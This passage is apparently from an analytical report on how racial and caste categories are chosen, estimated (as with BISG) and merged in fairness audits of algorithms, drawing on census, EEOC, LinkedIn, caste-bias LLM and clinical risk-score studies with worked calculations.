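| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.3% |
| Two or more races | 0.04 | 5 | 0.20 | 2.6% |

Dividing each product by their total, 7.65, gives the last column. Based on the surname alone, this person is probably white, but including the address raises the probability of being Black to 78 per cent.

The six groups come from the census tables used in the formula. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024) note in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* that these tables follow the federal standards. The Bayesian calculation would work with any list of groups, but a company can't estimate who is Filipino or Middle Eastern unless somebody has published surname and address data for those groups.

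BISG estimates can't supply the race data for a New York City audit either. BISG combines Asians and Pacific Islanders into one category, whereas the audit separates them, and the city doesn't accept inferred race in any case.

### Errors in the estimates

To calculate a group's selection rate, a company can count each person as partly belonging to every group:

estimated selection rate of group r = Σ [pᵢ(r) × Dᵢ] / Σ pᵢ(r)

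where pᵢ(r) is the estimated probability that person i belongs to group r, and Dᵢ is 1 if the algorithm selected that person and 0 otherwise. The person in the table counts as 0.784 of a Black applicant and 0.157 of a white one. This is usually more accurate than assigning everyone to their most likely group.

The weighted estimate can still hide a gap. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications from people with this surname in this area, and 784 of the applicants are Black. It approves 30 per cent of the Black applicants and 60 per cent of the others. BISG gives all 1,000 people the same racial probabilities, so the estimated approval rate is about 36 per cent for every group, and the 30-point gap disappears. Data from other surnames and areas may reveal part of the gap, but the method can't detect different treatment of people who share a surname and an area.

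The assumption about surnames is also false in some places. For example, Badrinarayanan and colleagues note that Asian Americans named Kim are more common in Los Angeles's Koreatown than in many other places where Asian Americans live. They add that researchers have found the method less accurate for younger people, possibly because the census data are old.

American Indians and multiracial people are especially hard to identify, since few surnames are typical of either group. In the LinkedIn team's illustration, none of the six made-up people has more than a 0.06 per cent probability of being American Indian. A company could report a precise-looking rate for American Indians that is based almost entirely on people who are not American Indian, each counted with a small weight.

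### LinkedIn's measurement system

LinkedIn uses BISG to test its own algorithms. About 6 per cent of its American members have answered a voluntary survey about their race, and they may differ from the members who did not. LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that the corrected results showed the right direction of bias but not reliably the right size.

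LinkedIn instead combines the survey answers with BISG estimates for its other members. It does not want to store a racial label for anyone, so one team holds the racial data and another holds the algorithm's scores and outcomes.

The first team randomly changes some survey answers before using them. With six categories, it keeps a true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 5), where a smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε were 2, it would keep about 60 per cent of the answers and change each of the rest to one of the other five categories at random. It then adds the BISG estimates and limits any probability that is close to certainty.

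The two teams encrypt their data and match the members without revealing who they are. The first team computes weighted totals from the encrypted scores, and the second decrypts only the totals. LinkedIn deletes the data on individuals afterwards, and members can opt out.

Part of the 2024 version existed only as a design, and its demonstrations left out some of the encryption. By 2026 LinkedIn was running the full system and had used it to test two AI ranking systems. The tests cover both the candidates an algorithm ranks and the people who view the rankings.

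This is good evidence that a large company can measure racial gaps without keeping a list of its users' races. But the encryption only protects privacy; it doesn't make the race estimates more accurate. The system still uses the 2010 census tables, and Osoba and colleagues list narrow categories among BISG's known limits.

### The categories as political compromises

The most common objection to official categories is that officials chose them for political reasons. Some of the best evidence comes from the EEOC (2026), which reviewed the history of its list of categories when it proposed to stop collecting the data.

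In 1966 employers had to report only four groups: "Negro", "Oriental", "American Indian" and "Spanish American". People with origins in Southeast Asia or the Indian subcontinent were in none of them. Instructions for government employers and schools in 1973 and 1974 put these people under "White", and by 1978 the EEOC had moved Southeast Asians to "Asian or Pacific Islander". The Hispanic category was renamed from "Spanish American" to "Spanish Surnamed American" and then to "Hispanic", and its definition also changed. According to the EEOC's former chief of reports, the agency originally relied on visual observation because it wanted to appease the NAACP, a leading civil rights organisation.

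None of these changes reflected a discovery about the people concerned. Researchers make a mistake if they treat "Asian" as a natural kind or assume that a racial category means the same in 1973 data as it does now.

The objection is less convincing as a reason for researchers to make up their own list. "Non-white" is also a construct, and a researcher can adopt it without public comments, tests or a written definition. Changes to the official categories are at least on record, so a reader can find out when they happened and adjust for them.

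### People the categories hide

Until 2024 the federal standard counted Middle Eastern and North African people as white, and most federal data still do. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, estimates that between 3.1 and 5.2 million of them lived in the United States in 2024. The lower figure counts people who report such an ancestry, and the higher one also uses race, birthplace, language and family relationships. Both figures have more than tripled since 1980.

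Even a large harm to Middle Eastern and North African people would hardly affect overall results for white people. The United States has roughly 190 million non-Hispanic white people by the older definition, and at most about 3 per cent of them are Middle Eastern or North African. If an algorithm approved half of all other white applicants and rejected every Middle Eastern or North African one, the white approval rate would fall only from 50 to about 49 per cent. An EEO-1 report, a New York City audit or a BISG estimate would not reveal the problem, because each counts the group as white.

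The law can protect groups that official statistics don't count separately. In *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled that a professor born in Iraq could sue for racial discrimination based on Arab ancestry. The EEOC's instructions to employers say that its categories don't determine whom Title VII protects. But a worker who brings such a case can't get statistical evidence for it from the employer's annual report.

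"Asian" has a similar problem, since it covers populations with very different incomes, health and migration histories. The EEOC observes that its categories can be used to compare Asian and white employees but not "Koreans and Indians". One solution is to collect finer categories that fit inside the official ones, as the 2024 standard asks federal agencies to do. Someone who records "Korean" and "Indian" can still report a result for "Asian" and compare it with the census.

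### The proposal to end employer reporting

Researchers who rely on a government's categories depend on that government to keep using them. On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the EEO-1 and its other workforce reports, weeks before the Census Bureau proposed dropping race from the census. The comment period closed on 24 August. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, expected a final rule before the end of the year and noted that employers still had to file for the current cycle.

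The EEOC argues that employers who see a racial imbalance in their reports may try to correct it by discriminating, for example against white men. It also thinks the reports may violate the Constitution, because the government makes employers classify people by race even when those employers haven't been accused of anything. The agency believes it can get better evidence by requesting records from employers it is investigating. It also objects that its own categories are arbitrary and encourage stereotypes.

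The agency also cites the cost, which it put at almost $275 million a year for employers and almost $4 million for itself in a press release (EEOC, 2026). The release said the requirement applies to over two million employers, but the EEOC estimates in the proposed rule that only 110,000 private employers file the EEO-1, which works out at about $2,500 each. Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, told the July meeting that at most 4.5 per cent of covered employers face a complaint each year, so most of the reports "sit gathering dust". That percentage is apparently based on the figure of over two million, so it is a poor guide to how many of the employers that actually file face complaints.

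Kotagal, who voted against the proposal, argued that without the reports discrimination would continue but be harder to prove. Investigators use the reports to decide which complaints may be part of a wider pattern, before they request more records. State agencies, researchers and journalists also use the published totals, which cover more than 56 million employees. Greene (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that without the reports, the public would know less about how many women and minorities hold top positions.

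The Vallarta case supports Kotagal's view that the reports are useful, since the EEOC relied on one under its current leadership. It also shows that the data can help non-Hispanic workers, although the EEOC complains that the reports focus attention on minorities. The constitutional argument is separate, because collecting useful data could still be unlawful. The complaint about arbitrary categories isn't clearly a reason to end the reports, because more detailed categories would also address it.

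The EEOC wants to delete sections of the federal employment regulations, including section 1602.7, which New York City's Local Law 144 cites to define its categories. The city could replace the citation by writing the seven categories into its own law. California, Illinois and Massachusetts would continue to collect workforce data on forms much like the EEO-1. Researchers could keep using the published definitions, but they would have no new national figures on private employers to compare their results with.

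## The case for choosing or measuring categories to fit the context

Some researchers think the right way to record race depends on how an algorithm could harm people. They think a researcher has to identify the possible harm first and then choose or measure categories to match, rather than default to a two-group test or a census list.

### Several measures of race

Hanna and colleagues make this argument most fully. They draw on critical race theory, a school of legal and social thought that studies how institutions produce racial inequality. They also draw on sociology to object to treating race as an attribute. Most sociologists see race as relational, meaning that a person is Black or white because of how other people and institutions treat that person's ancestry and appearance.

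If race is relational, a racial label records a judgement that someone made at a particular time. In 1960 the US census began asking people to identify their own race, which interviewers had previously decided. The sociologist Matthew Snipp called this a "fundamental redefinition of race". The word therefore covers several variables, and Hanna and colleagues adapt a list of them by another sociologist, Wendy Roth:

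| Dimension | Typical measure | Outcomes it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question about how people see themselves | Voting, political mobilisation, choice of where to live |
| Self-classification | A box ticked on a form | Population change, rates of disease |
| Observed race, from appearance | An interviewer's judgement at first sight | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
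| Observed race, from interaction | An interviewer's judgement after hearing the person's accent, language or surname | Discrimination at work and in housing |
| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Discrimination as people perceive it |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair texture, and the shape of the eyes, nose and lips | Discrimination, criminal justice, health care |

Hanna's team left ancestry off their list, although Roth includes it, because biomedical researchers and sociologists had criticised the use of race to describe genetic ancestry. Their list therefore conflicts with the American standard, which defines most of its categories by ancestry. Someone checking the accuracy of a genetic test would still need to consider ancestry.

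The same person can be classified differently on different dimensions of race. Pamela Oliver, who studies imprisonment in Wisconsin, told Hanna's team that a person's race can change from one record to the next within one jurisdiction. Self-classification may also change. Saperstein and Penner found that Americans who had lost a job or gone to prison were more likely to "darken" themselves in later surveys, although Benthall and Haynes note that other sociologists attribute this to measurement error.

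Hanna and colleagues conclude that researchers who choose the wrong dimension of race can misstate a disparity or miss part of it. But in a study they cite, Howell and Emerson compared five ways of measuring race in the United States and found that a five-group measure of self-identified race explained more of the variation in income, housing and health than the others. A question similar to the census one therefore seems to work well for studying broad social inequality.

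### A face recogniser, a lender and a police stop

A face recogniser uses only an image, not the person's surname or ancestry. It may fail on darker faces because the training photographs contained few of them or because the camera exposed them badly. Researchers should therefore measure phenotype, such as skin tone.

For a lender, the best way to measure race depends on whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision. A loan officer who talks to applicants by phone can react to an accent or a surname, which calls for observed race based on interaction. If an algorithm decides from a form, nobody sees or hears the applicant, so the harm comes through income, address and credit history. The race the applicant ticked on a form is then a reasonable measure, and the lender can compare it with population figures.

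A police officer deciding whether to search a driver reacts mainly to appearance, so the relevant measure is the race the officer sees. Suppose officers search 20 per cent of drivers they take to be Hispanic and 10 per cent of those they take to be white. Suppose also that they see 60 per cent of self-described Hispanic drivers as Hispanic and the rest as white, and that they mistake 5 per cent of self-described white drivers for Hispanic. By self-report, the search rates are

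Hispanic: 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 16%

white: 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 10% = 10.5%

The gap by self-report is 5.5 points, but the gap in how officers treat the people they see is 10 points. In general,

gap by self-report = gap by observed race × (p − q)

where p is the share of self-described Hispanic drivers whom officers see as Hispanic, and q is the share of self-described white drivers whom they see as Hispanic. The more often officers misjudge people, the more self-report understates the discrimination. This assumes that officers react only to appearance. If software also sends more patrols to Hispanic neighbourhoods, everyone who lives there faces more stops, and self-report would pick up some of that.

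Sometimes a racial comparison isn't needed. Hanna and colleagues cite Rashida Richardson and co-authors' study of predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will happen. In 9 of the 13 jurisdictions studied, the software had used data from a period when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. That is a good reason to distrust the forecasts, even without error rates by race.

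### Skin tone

Skin tone is the best-known alternative to race in this research. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred it to racial labels in their 2018 test of face-analysis software, partly because appearance varies widely within each racial category. Good results for lighter-skinned people in a "Black" group, for example, could hide errors on darker faces. Using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, Buolamwini and Gebru found that the software misclassified the gender of up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

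Skin tone also matters outside computer vision. Benthall and Haynes cite studies showing that American schools and courts treat lighter-skinned Black people better than darker-skinned Black people. An audit with a single Black group would average over that difference.

But skin tone misses many differences between racial groups. A Nigerian and a Tamil can have the same skin tone, and a face recogniser that does badly on East Asian faces could pass a test that compares only light and dark skin. Mickel points out that in Latin America, hair texture and facial structure help determine who counts as Black, so people with similar skin can end up in different groups. Skin tone also doesn't indicate a person's surname, accent or neighbourhood. Hanna and colleagues think the move to phenotype was right for computer vision, but warn researchers not to equate phenotype with race. They are especially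 wary of categories based on facial measurements, because earlier scientists used such measurements to justify racism.

Three measures are in common use:

- **The Fitzpatrick scale** has six types. Dermatologists designed it to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, and it makes few distinctions among darker tones.
- **The Monk Skin Tone scale** has ten shades. The sociologist Ellis Monk developed it, and Google released it in 2022 for testing its products and for other researchers to use.
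- **The individual typology angle** is a calculation from measured colour: arctan((L* − 50)/b*) × 180/π, where L* is lightness and b* is yellowness. It removes the human judge, but when researchers calculate it from a photograph, the lighting affects the result.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed using both the Monk scale and the typology angle to test pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Skin colour itself could cause errors in the readings, so racial labels would be a poor substitute for measuring it.

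### How people come to be placed in a category

Mickel focuses more on how people come to be given a racial label, a process she calls racialisation, than on which dimension a researcher picks. People attach racial meaning to features such as skin colour, eye shape and accent, and which features count depends on the place and situation.

In the Dominican Republic, people use "Black" to describe Haitians, so a dark-skinned Dominican in New York may not tick the Black box on a census form, even if most Americans would see them as Black. Some Filipino Americans identify culturally as Latino, but schools tend to treat them as Asian, and researchers have put them in both groups. In Australia, "Black" can refer to Aboriginal people, while in South Africa many people of mixed African ancestry are called "coloured", though Americans would call them Black. If developers built a dataset around the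 Australian meaning and didn't document it, an American team could use the "Black" column without realising that it describes a different population.

Mickel also used the COMPAS data to train six versions of a simple model to predict reoffending. None used race as an input, and they differed only in which groups' records were in the training data. Overall accuracy ranged only from 67.4 to 68.0 per cent, but the true positive rate for Hispanic defendants was 35.6 per cent when she trained the model on white and Hispanic people and 46.7 per cent with Black and Hispanic people.

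The Hispanic result is weaker than it looks. The percentages match 16 and 21 people out of 45, so the difference is probably five defendants. The rate for white defendants, a larger group, also varied, from 44.4 to 51.7 per cent. A plausible reason for this pattern is that recorded reoffending was higher among Black defendants, so a model trained without them tends to rate everyone as less risky. Two of Mickel's "white/non-white" training sets contained no Black people, which a reader couldn't tell from the label.

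Mickel's remedy is a documentation form called CIRCSheets, with 25 questions for anyone who builds a dataset or model. They cover the categories, how people come to be in them, the cultural setting, the treatment of multiracial people, and the developers' own background and whom they consulted. When Mickel filled in a sheet for COMPAS, she had to mark many answers as unknown, including who decided each defendant's race and what happened to multiracial people. The form is therefore most useful when the people who collect the data fill it in, because later users often can't recover the answers. Mickel adds that developers will gain little if they treat it as one more checklist.

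### Finding segregated groups in the data

Benthall and Haynes distrust racial labels, but they also think an algorithm that ignores race will reproduce racial inequality. They propose looking for segregation, which they consider the main mechanism that sustains racial inequality, and deriving the groups from the data.

Their method begins with a list of yes/no features for each person, covering appearance (perhaps taken from photographs), class and national origin. The researcher adds up these features for the residents of each neighbourhood. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, then finds the combination of features on which the neighbourhoods differ most. Each person gets a score on that combination, and a cut-off divides people into two groups. The researcher can then use group membership as the protected attribute A in an ordinary fairness test.

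Take two invented neighbourhoods:

| Feature | First neighbourhood | Second neighbourhood | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| Low income | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Born abroad | 15% | 15% | 0 points |

With only two neighbourhoods, the weights are proportional to the differences, so darker skin has a weight of 0.6, low income 0.4 and foreign birth 0. If the cut-off is 0.5, the disadvantaged group is everyone with darker skin. If it is 0.3, the group also includes people with lighter skin and low incomes. Benthall and Haynes give no rule for setting the cut-off, though it determines whom the fairness test protects.

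A second version uses social ties instead of addresses. The researcher adds up the features of each pair of connected people, finds the main dimension of difference between pairs, and divides people as before. A coefficient then measures how segregated the resulting groups are:

r = (Σ eᵢᵢ − Σ aᵢbᵢ) / (1 − Σ aᵢbᵢ)

Here eᵢᵢ is the share of ties that link two members of group i, and aᵢbᵢ is the share expected by chance. With two equally connected groups and 90 per cent of ties within groups, r = (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A value of 1 means that nobody has a tie outside their own group.

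Groups defined this way vary by place and change as segregation changes, so a researcher in São Paulo wouldn't have to use American labels. The method could also reveal a segregated group that no government recognises.

However, Benthall and Haynes had not implemented or tested any of this. The main dimension of segregation might be wealth or age, in which case the test would miss racial inequality. They suggest checking the groups against people's racial labels, which means collecting the labels after all. The method also needs photographs and details of income and origin, which are more intrusive to collect than a racial label.

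Hanna and colleagues agree with much of this account of the problem but reject the proposed solution. Race already affects how people treat each other, they argue, so replacing it with something "race-like" avoids the problem. Groups based on where people live may be of little use for studying courts, schools or employers. And people will probably read the new groups as races, just as customers of genetic testing companies treat ancestry results as race despite scientists' warnings.

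The law article *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* warns that developers who decide which variables stand in for race are making a judgement that courts used to make, and that they can create new classes of people who then receive different treatment. The article is about proxies in general, but the concern also applies to categories chosen or measured to fit the context. A group that exists only in a company's model has no name, so its members can't easily find out that they belong to it or object.

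### Caste in India

American categories would put almost everyone in India into one group, "Asian", but caste, a hierarchy of hereditary groups, is one of the main social divides there. The hierarchy traditionally has four broad ranks (Brahmin, Kshatriya, Vaishya and Shudra), each containing many smaller castes. Dalits, whom higher castes once treated as "untouchable", rank below all four. For affirmative action, the government instead classifies people as Scheduled Castes (mainly Dalits), Scheduled Tribes, Other Backward Classes, or "General", which covers everyone else.

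In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half of the prompts asked for the characters' castes. The researchers used government records to assign each caste to its official group, then compared each group's share of the characters with its share of the state's population. In stories about births in Uttar Pradesh, General castes were overrepresented by 54 percentage points. The smallest gap was 34 points, in Odisha. Asking for "another" or "a different" story helped in some states and overcorrected in others.

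The population figures are a weak point. Seth and colleagues attribute them to the 2011 census, but Indian censuses since independence have counted only Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes separately. The split between General castes and Other Backward Classes must therefore come from another source or an estimate. Gaps as large as 54 points would probably remain with more accurate figures.

*Sima AIunty* (2026) used the traditional ranks instead. Its researchers asked five language models to rate possible marriage partners while varying caste and income. The models rated matches within a caste highest, and ratings fell as the two castes grew further apart in the hierarchy. When two castes were equally distant, the models generally preferred the higher one, and they penalised Dalits further. The official groups would have suited this study poorly, because "General" combines Brahmins with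 other high castes and would have hidden the order among them. The official groups made more sense for Seth's comparison with the population. Recording every candidate as "Asian" would have shown no caste differences in either study.

### Comparing results

The two caste studies also show a drawback of choosing categories to fit the question. One found a Dalit penalty and the other found a shortage of Scheduled Caste characters, so comparing their results does not show whether newer models are less biased.

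India's 2027 census will record everyone's caste for the first time since 1931, Kumar (2026) reports in *Caste returns to census after 1931*. The form is unlikely to include a list of castes, and officials will record whatever people answer, according to The Pioneer's *Census 2027 to collect caste details for first time* (2026). Bhardwaj (2026) reports in *Is Caste Census Only In Name?* that opposition leaders have asked how this can work without lists prepared for each state. Their concern is reasonable, because a separate government survey in 2011 let people name their own caste and produced about 4.6 million different names, compared with 4,147 in the 1931 census. Even when people describe themselves in their own words, someone has to sort the answers into groups before anyone can calculate a rate.

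Hanna and colleagues suggest collecting several measures of race where possible. A researcher could then report results both by official category, for comparison with other studies, and by the measure that fits the harm being studied. This largely answers the objection, but it requires more data about each person.

### The risks of collecting more data

Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, describe risks of collecting demographic data to make algorithms fairer. The most obvious is that someone uses the data to discriminate. Another is that an organisation collects data for one purpose and later uses it for a different one. For example, the US government developed a tool called PATTERN, which relies partly on demographic data, to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. In March 2020, officials began using it to decide which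 prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic.

Data collection can harm a community even if most of its members never share anything. US immigration authorities bought phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants, so data about some people helped the government watch many others. People who expect such harm may withhold information. Many users of the dating app Grindr stopped sharing their HIV status after learning that the company had passed it to analytics firms.

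These risks complicate the contextual approach, because the measures best suited to detecting discrimination often give people the least control. People who report their own race know what they have disclosed, but users may never find out that a company paid someone to judge their race from their photographs. One compromise is to label only a small sample, which Andrus and Villeneuve consider workable for studying discrimination based on how people look.

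Encryption like LinkedIn's gives people no say in how a company uses their data. Andrus and Villeneuve therefore favour data trusts, in which an independent trustee manages the data, and cooperatives that members run themselves. They point to Indigenous tribes in North America that have collected their own data and rejected outside definitions of membership based on "blood quantum", the fraction of a person's ancestry that is Native. They admit that companies have little reason to cooperate with such bodies unless they are forced to.

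### Choosing the schema that shows parity

An auditor who is free to use any schema can pick one that makes the algorithm look fair. The invented bank passed its test once Black and Asian applicants were combined into one group. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that companies holding the data can "selectively tweak" their systems and present them as fair while improving little for the people affected.

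The temptation to choose a flattering schema grows with the number of options. Suppose an algorithm is unfair and each schema has a 20 per cent chance of missing the unfairness. If those chances are independent, an auditor who tries five schemas and picks the most flattering result has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of being able to report parity. Real schemas overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 20 per cent.

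An honest researcher can reach different conclusions from the same data. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates. It found no detectable preference when the candidates differed only in ethnicity, but it did find one when other traits could differ as they typically do between the groups. Both answers are legitimate, so a researcher should either report the range or openly defend one choice. Leavitt's choice concerns which traits to hold fixed, but the same reasoning applies to choosing categories.

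Defenders of the contextual approach give much the same reply. Hanna and colleagues ask researchers to explain their categories and measurements, and why they use them. Benthall and Haynes want datasets to record who assigned each racial label, when and in what circumstances. This would be a real change, because most fairness papers still give no reason for their categories.

An auditor who only has to explain the choice of schema can still try five and write a persuasive defence of the one with the preferred results. To prevent this, the auditor has to publish the schema before seeing the results, as medical researchers do when they register a trial's main outcome in advance, and then report any others tried.

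It is unclear whether any computer science conference or technical standard required this in 2025 or 2026. In medicine, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells authors to define how they determined race or ethnicity and to justify its relevance, but they can do so after the analysis. New York City's rules on hiring tools fix the racial categories that auditors must use. This prevents auditors from choosing categories that produce a favourable result, but it also means that no audit has to check whether a video-interview tool marks down applicants for their accent or skin tone.

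## What merging or dropping groups hides

How much the choice of racial categories matters depends on how far results differ between the groups a researcher merges or drops. Suppose 2,000 people truly qualify for a training programme. An algorithm correctly identifies 800 of the 1,000 white people among them, 420 of the 600 Black people and 380 of the 400 Asian people. These results give four different gaps in true positive rates:

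| Comparison | True positive rates | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| White/non-white | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0 |
| Black/white | 0.70 and 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Black/non-Black | 0.70 and 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Black, white and Asian | 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95 | 0.25 |

As in the bank example, a merged group's rate is the average of its members' rates, weighted by size:

merged rate = Σ (n_g × r_g) / Σ n_g

Here r_g is the rate for group g. For a true positive rate, n_g is the number of people in the group who qualify. The non-white rate is therefore (600 × 0.70 + 400 × 0.95) / 1,000 = 0.80.

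An average always lies between its lowest and highest values, so merging groups can shrink the largest gap between groups but never widen it. The gap for one particular group can still grow. Here, Black people are further behind non-Black people than behind white people, because the Asian rate raises the non-Black average.

In this example the Black and Asian rates cancel out, but merging can also hide a group simply because it is small, as happens with the Middle Eastern applicants counted as white.

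Merging groups hides less when their rates are similar. *Inside the Black Box* (2023), a study of models that predict which students will succeed at college, merges Asian and white students into a "privileged" group, and Black, Hispanic and multiracial students into an "unprivileged" one. The probability of attainment was 89 per cent for Asian students and 84 per cent for white students, compared with 60 per cent for Black students and 61 per cent for Hispanic students, so two groups summarise this measure fairly well. But the separate results show that the models treat Black students more unfairly than Hispanic students, a difference the merged comparison hides.

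Dropping a group removes its results altogether. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, a review, describes a test of four algorithms that predicted which of 112,077 patients would return to hospital after bowel cancer surgery. The algorithms passed the four-fifths rule for Black and white patients and failed it only for "Other", a mixed group with less than 6 per cent of the patients. If the test had covered only Black and white patients, the algorithms would have passed. The failure is hard to interpret, though, because "Other" may include patients whose race the hospital recorded wrongly.

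### Twenty-six groups in one emergency department

Official categories also merge distinct groups. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) measured the disparities this hides, using 418,000 visits by 201,000 adults to a Boston emergency department. Patients could choose a broad label such as "Asian" or a more specific one such as "Asian - Chinese".

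The team compared four coarse groups (white, Black, Hispanic/Latino and Asian) with 26 granular groups, meaning ones finer than the main official categories. Four of the 26 contain the people who gave only a broad label. These four groups account for 92 per cent of visits by white patients and 83 per cent of visits by Black patients, but only 39 per cent for Asian patients and 9 per cent for Hispanic patients. None of the 26 groups includes American Indians or Pacific Islanders.

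The study covers three outcomes: hospital admission (about 45 per cent of visits), death in hospital or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours (6 per cent), and a return to the emergency department within 72 hours (3 per cent). It tests five risk scores. Two, NEWS and CART, are existing scores based on vital signs and age. For the other three, the team trained one model per outcome on 64 features such as symptoms and medical history.

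Two of the four metrics are the false positive rate and the false negative rate, which is 1 minus the true positive rate. The third, AUROC, is the probability that a random patient with the outcome has a higher score than a random patient without it. The fourth, AUPRC, summarises the trade-off between finding patients with the outcome and raising false alarms, and tends to be higher where the outcome is common. The merging formula works for the two error rates but not for AUROC or AUPRC, which also depend on how patients from different groups rank against each other.

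Four coarse groups and three outcomes give 12 combinations for each metric. The table shows how many of these had at least one granular group that differed significantly from its coarse group.

| Metric | Trained models | NEWS | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| False negative rate | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| AUPRC | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| AUROC | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Total out of 48 | 34 | 22 | 32 |

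Movva and colleagues used standard deviation, a measure of how spread out a set of numbers is, to compare the variation between coarse groups with the variation within them. For the variation between groups, they took the standard deviation of the four coarse results. For the variation within groups, they took the standard deviation among the granular groups inside each coarse group and averaged it over the four. For the trained models, the variation within coarse groups was larger in 9 of the 12 pairs of outcome and metric, and in some it was more than twice as large. Comparing only the four coarse groups would therefore often miss more variation than it found.

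Results for small groups can vary widely by chance, so the team checked whether the differences were real. They split the data at random 1,000 times, each time training the models on 30 per cent of patients and testing them on the other 70 per cent. For NEWS and CART, which need no training, they drew 1,000 random samples of visits with replacement. They multiplied every p-value by 312, the number of comparisons (3 outcomes × 4 metrics × 26 groups), so a difference counted as significant only if its original p-value was below about 0.00016.

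They also shrank the coarse groups to about 15 per cent of their size, which made them as small on average as the granular groups. The variation within coarse groups was still larger for the same 9 pairs. This is convincing evidence that small samples alone didn't produce the result. The random splits are less convincing, because they reuse the same patients and probably understate how much the results would change with new ones. But the samples for NEWS and CART don't have that weakness, and they also show many differences.

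Group size was not significantly related to any of the four metrics for hospital admission or for death or intensive care. How often a group had the outcome mattered more. Brazilians, for example, were admitted less often than white patients as a whole, and the model missed more of those who did need admission while raising fewer false alarms. Symptoms also varied, with hypothyroidism nearly three times as common among Indian patients as among other Asian patients.

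The same urgency rating could also mean different things in different groups. Nurses rate each arriving patient's urgency from 1 to 5. Within three of the four coarse groups, the link between this rating and later death or intensive care varied among the granular groups. Movva and colleagues suggest that the ratings may work better for some groups than for others.

A Black/white comparison can hide differences within the Black group. *Using broad race categories in medicine hides true health risks* (Waldron, 2023) lists Africans, Caribbeans and Cape Verdeans among the groups whose results often differed from the average. Patients who gave only "Black" had more health problems than those who gave a more specific label, possibly because more of those with specific labels were immigrants, who are often healthier than US-born people of similar background.

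These results come from one hospital, so they are weak evidence about Brazilians or Koreans elsewhere. They also depend on which broad group the team assigned each granular group to. The team followed census guidelines in counting Brazilians as white, a classification some people dispute. Counting them as Hispanic would move some of the variation within the white group to the Hispanic group.

Using finer racial categories won't reveal every failure either. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) used software to search chest X-rays for groups of similar images on which a model did badly. It found groups with less than 60 per cent accuracy, compared with around 90 per cent for most groups. The low-accuracy groups didn't match patients' sex, age or ethnicity. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) found larger gaps between discovered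 groups than between the usual ones. In one of the discovered groups, the model flagged about 98 per cent of patients whether or not they had the condition.

### Training with one, two or more than ten labels

Fine categories can be useful for testing an algorithm without being the best ones for training it. Wang and colleagues tested this on their Californian data from Folktables, using an ordinary neural network and five fairness algorithms to predict people's incomes and whether they had long commutes. They compared three versions of the data that differed only in their racial labels. The first had a single label for all Asians and Pacific Islanders, the second had two (Asian, and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander), and the third had more than ten, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Japanese.

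The researchers measured the largest gap in true positive rates among the ten-plus groups, whichever labels an algorithm trained on. Training on the finest labels did not always produce the smallest gap, even though those labels matched the groups used in the test. On the commuting task, the smallest gap, 0.03 ± 0.01, came from the subgroup fairness method by Kearns and colleagues, trained with two labels.

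Wang and colleagues give two possible reasons. One is overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the training data. The experiment included groups with as few as 300 people and 30 positive outcomes. Suppose an algorithm would correctly identify 80 per cent of both Hmong and Cambodian people with the outcome, but by chance identifies only 21 of the 30 Hmong people with the outcome in the training data, or 70 per cent. A fairness method that has a Hmong label may raise Hmong scores to close this 10-point gap, which would create a real gap among new people. If the two groups shared a label, the method would not have made this change.

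The other possible reason for merging groups is that some are similar enough for an algorithm to learn more from their combined records. How much each reason applies depends on the method. Methods that adjust decisions after a model has made them estimate only one or two numbers per group, so they are less likely to overfit and can more safely use detailed group labels.

The team did a similar experiment with people in the "Other" racial category. They gave these people their own label, moved each person to the racial group of the most similar person in the data, or left them out of training. A separate label often gave the most accurate predictions of employment, but no approach was consistently best for income. An earlier study of the 2000 census had found that 97 per cent of people who ticked "Other" were Hispanic. That is a reason to treat them as a group, but it wasn't enough to tell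 which method would work.

Wang and colleagues recommend choosing training labels through experiments and knowledge of the context. For testing, they recommend using the most detailed groups available, with error bars for small groups. Both experiments used one state and one year of data, so they show that coarser training labels can help but not how often.

### Four rules for multiracial people

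A researcher who needs one race per person has to do something with people who report several. The choice can change both the size of a group and its results. There are four common rules:

- Drop multiracial people from the data.
- Pool them in a group of their own.
- Count them in every group they chose.
- Assign them to a minority group.

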